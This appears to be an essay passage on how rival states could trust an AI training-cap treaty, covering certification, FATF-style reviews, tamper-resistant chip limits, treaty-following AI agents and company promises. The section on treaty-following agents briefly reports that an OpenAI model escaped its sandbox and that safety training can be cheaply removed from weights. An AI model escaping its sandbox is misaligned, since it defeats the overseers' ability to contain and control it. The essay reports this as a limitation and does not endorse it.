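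Governments might agree to slow down if a warning sign appears more readily than they would accept a cap, since they would have to do little until then. But most of the signs would appear first inside a company, and Anthropic's private account of its research speed was already more worrying than its public one. Years without a warning sign would also give state B no evidence of whether state A would slow down when one came.

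### Certifying states instead of companies

Even with both laws in force, B cannot easily tell how well A's regulator enforces them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an International AI Organization assess this and certify whole states.

Member states of an international organization would first agree on minimum standards. Each state would then license its developers, any model whose training exceeded a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organization would certify a state if it found that the state had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could also stop selling chips to that state.

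If national regulators dealt with the companies, foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. Secrecy is a concern because states are widely believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. An international AI organization could also monitor companies directly for governments that lacked the staff.

Civil aviation already uses a version of this system. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. It restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law.

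Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version in which, after some lead time, a state could remain certified only if it had written the trade bans into its own law. States often hesitate to punish a violator because each would like the others to bear the burden. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. But if one large market left, others might follow, and the stronger version could collapse.

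A certifier would also have to compare very different laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. The certifier could judge the laws by their results instead of their wording, but results are harder to measure.

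Trade bans work best against a state that depends on its trading partners more than they depend on it. If state A had the best models, a government that shut them out would put its own businesses at a disadvantage. The proposal also doesn't cover AI that a state builds for its armed forces or spies.

### Evidence from the rules on dirty money

The closest existing test of this idea is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the FATF is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because banks, like AI developers, are private companies that compete across borders. Wagman, who once chaired the FATF's risk group, wants expert panels to assess both states and companies, with better market access for those that comply and rising costs for those that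 don't. This would require an understanding between the United States and China, but only a broader coalition such as the G20 could apply enough pressure.

Under the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), officials from other countries review each government's laws and, since 2013, how well they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses can be put on the "grey list", which means that it has promised to fix them by agreed dates and that FATF monitors it more closely in the meantime (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). FATF's standards are not a treaty and it cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors impose most of the penalty. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

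This pressure changes laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing. In a 2022 review, FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

Enforcement has improved much less. The same review found that only 9 per cent of countries were effective at keeping criminals from hiding behind companies. A more recent assessment, on terrorist financing, found major structural deficiencies in 69 per cent of jurisdictions, according to FATF's contribution to the summit publication *G7 France*. More encouragingly, the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis' *About the FATF*, which summarises one of FATF's annual reports, says that 11 grey-listed countries had notably improved their investigations and prosecutions, and 15 had improved supervision or compliance by private companies. But those are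 FATF's own figures, and some of the countries might have improved anyway.

Reviewers have responded by examining results more closely. The trade publication AML Intelligence reports that countries now go on the list for failing to fight money laundering effectively, whereas in the past they went on it for gaps in their laws. An AI certifier should examine results from the start, for example by asking to see which training runs a regulator had inspected, what it had found and whether any developer had changed its plans.

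The United States is the most worrying case for B. In 2006 and 2016, reviewers gave it the lowest rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, yet it never went on the grey list. The Basel Institute on Governance explains that listing depends mainly on broad failure, such as poor ratings on at least 15 of the 40 standards, so a country can avoid it despite one glaring weakness. In January 2021 Congress required companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies.

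Politics may also affect the ratings. AML Intelligence notes that critics often accuse FATF of bending to political influence, and *Opening the Door*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a long-standing culture of privacy around FATF's reviews. The reviews are also slow. FATF now aims to assess each member every six years, while a large training run takes about 100 days. B could use reviews like these to judge whether A's regulator was generally competent, but they would be very unlikely to catch a particular breach.

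### Limits built into chips

A device that stopped forbidden runs automatically would leave less to A's regulator. Engineers have proposed adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how rival states might come to trust such chips:

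- They agree on a design, or each bloc supplies its own processor and the chip works only when the two agree.
- Inspectors from several countries watch production and test a random sample of finished chips.
- An international body keeps a register of chips, including older ones without the new processor, and checks them for tampering.
- The processor refuses any computation that breaks the agreed rules, and accepts new rules only if all or most of the member states have signed them cryptographically.

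The random sample could be small. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

The main attraction for B is that no American president could cancel the rules alone. A could still leave by making new chips without the processor, but this would take time, and B would probably notice. The greatest danger is a secret flaw, because a state that found one could unlock its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked. If the rules required unanimity, that state could also refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw.

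Some designs would instead make each chip depend on a licence that other states could decline to renew. That would give B a quick way to punish a breach, but it would also let B switch off data centres that A's hospitals and banks relied on. A would probably demand strict limits on when B could refuse to renew a licence.

No chip yet does all this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including counters that reliably measure training, are the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032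 and 2034. The extra circuits would be cheap, and one design would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

Tens of millions of unprotected chips could be in use by then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as dangerous training came to need less computing power, the first part of enforcement to fail would be finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, a site of that size could complete a run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, but would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore help enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but not a cap one-thirtieth as high.

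Owners' records are another way to find missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. The rest belonged to Chinese owners, smaller companies or unidentified owners.

Simpler checks could start much sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that officials ask buyers, at short notice, to return a few randomly chosen chips. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If those chips really had gone elsewhere, a request for ten random chips would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The paper stresses that officials would still need to investigate and act after such a check.

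### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Developers could also build a treaty's limits into their AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey their users except when an instruction would violate a particular treaty. Once states had agreed on the text, developers would train or otherwise design the agents to consult it before acting. When the wording was unclear, an agent would apply the usual legal rules for interpreting treaties, or special rules the states had agreed on, and an international tribunal could settle disputes. The proposal also favours treating the agents' actions as the state's own, so that a government could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

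The proposal covers agents deployed by states, not private companies, so it would not by itself stop a developer from exceeding a cap. It could be extended to companies' agents, which would matter more as AI took over more research. If agents planned and launched most training runs, an agent that refused to start a forbidden run would make it harder for the company to go ahead.

It would be a fairly weak obstacle for now. Today's models can explain a treaty, but developers cannot make them reliably follow any instruction, as OpenAI found when one of its models escaped its sandbox. Whoever holds a model's weights can also remove its training cheaply, as Patell and Guest point out. A developer that wanted to exceed the cap could retrain its agents or give the job to people, and B would have no simple way to find out.

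### Promises from the companies themselves

B might feel safer if the developers also made promises in their own names. On 29 September 2026 Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. They promised "robust internal controls" against hacking and partnerships with outside auditors, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and includes no procedure for checking compliance.

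Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency rather than company executives. David Sacks argued that existing law would punish negligent companies, but safety advocates replied that it would do so only after the damage was done. Khanna's change would matter more to a treaty partner, because an agency could pass on an auditor's warning while there was still time to stop a training run.

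The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that the American government raised the idea of asking developers in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. Developers could at least compare dangerous incidents without waiting for legislation, but each would have to trust competitors that might gain by withholding theirs.

Company promises can be stronger than the White House accord. Under the Privacy Shield, a 2016 arrangement between the EU and the United States, more than 5,000 American companies publicly promised to protect Europeans' data. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke its promise, because American law treats this as deceiving consumers. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2020, mainly because the companies' promises could not bind the American government,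 whose intelligence agencies could still get at the data.

A public promise to stay below a training cap might give the commission similar power, if the commission could show that customers cared about the promise. A developer could go further by depositing money that it would lose if it broke the cap. In the earlier example of a forbidden run worth $2 billion, the deposit, like the fine, would have to exceed $8 billion. Few companies would deposit that much voluntarily unless their rivals had to do the same.

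### Public ownership

A government that owned the developers could tell them to stay below the cap. It would also find it harder to disown a breach, because a project under its direct control would be acting for the state. But a minority stake would achieve little. For example, when the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed not to take a board seat. Buying control of the leading AI developers would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and courts would require the government to pay.

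Secrecy might be a bigger problem than money. A state laboratory would probably work closely with the armed forces, and officials could classify its training records, forbid its staff to speak to foreign inspectors and prosecute those who did. The laboratory might also fall outside the rules agreed by other states, since both the certification plan and the AI Act exclude military systems. B would worry less about a company disobeying its government and more about the government itself cheating, as the Soviet Union did through Biopreparat.

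Several governments could own the project together, so each could watch the others. The European company Urenco, which enriches uranium for power stations, is a rare example. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under a 1970 treaty that forbids it to make uranium for weapons, and their governments supervise it jointly. Private energy companies own the German third. The arrangement has lasted for more than 50 years, but in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took secret centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb.

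*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a similar project for all frontier AI, with protected chips used to confirm that nobody trained large models outside it. The paper acknowledges that this would demand a lot of governments today. Urenco's founders were allies with modest enrichment programmes, whereas the United States would have to share its lead with China.

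### Promising restraint after winning the race

If A's developers pulled far ahead despite the treaty, B would need assurance that A would not use its power to threaten B's survival. Patell and Guest study this assurance.

In a simple model, a restrained state gains nothing by dominating its rivals, while an aggressive one gains an amount V. Either kind loses an amount m if it breaks a promise of restraint, so an aggressive state will keep its promise only if m is at least as large as V. If dominance were worth 100 points and a state lost 30 by breaking its promise, rivals would have no reason to believe an aggressive state. Regular payments over many years would fail for the same reason as sunk costs, since an aggressive state would make them too.

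The United States could begin with modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and first strikes. Patell and Guest think that each step would be weak alone but that several together might reassure a rival already unsure about the danger.

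Some more speculative proposals try to increase what a state would lose by breaking its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

A penalty that starts automatically has a precedent in the Iran nuclear deal. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Council members friendly to Iran could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. An AI treaty could halt chip sales to a state 30 days after a complaint unless the members voted to continue them. The rule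 would need some protection against false complaints, because a state could use one to cut off a rival's chips.

Patell and Guest find that a promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when rivals are certain that the United States alone will obtain powerful new capabilities. Reassurance is easier if rivals doubt that AI can deliver such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that the country would abuse it. They might then need only enough reassurance to make an early attack seem unwise. A training cap helps because it applies before any state is that powerful, when other states can still impose serious penalties.

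### Which numbers each device changes

The table uses the earlier numerical example, with B discovering 40 per cent of breaches in time. The improvements are guesses, and each row changes only the numbers it lists.

| Device | What changes | Chance that the promise holds | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.47 | −0.2 |
| Both laws in force and upheld in court first | The chances of passing the law and surviving in court both become 1 | 0.70 | 1.6 |
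| Small steps | B's average loss from a failure falls from 4 to 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Certification with trade bans | Company compliance rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and political survival from 0.95 to 0.97 a year | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Limits built into chips | Company compliance and yearly political survival both rise to 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Promises from companies | Company compliance rises to 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.1 |
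| Chips held abroad | Political survival rises to 0.97 a year | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| Public ownership | Company compliance rises to 0.98, but B discovers only 20 per cent of breaches in time | 0.52 | −0.4 |

Waiting for both laws helps most because it removes two of the four doubts before B gives anything up. Public ownership makes the promise more likely to hold but leaves B worse off, because B would miss more of the breaches that still occurred. Limits built into chips work well in theory, but B could not have them before the early 2030s.

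Some of the devices work well together. If both states waited for their laws to survive in court, submitted to certification and then moved in small steps, the promise would have a 0.82 chance of holding. B could then expect to gain about 2.8 points, close to the 4 points a perfect promise would be worth. But if B thought its freedom to race was worth 3 points, it would still refuse to sign.
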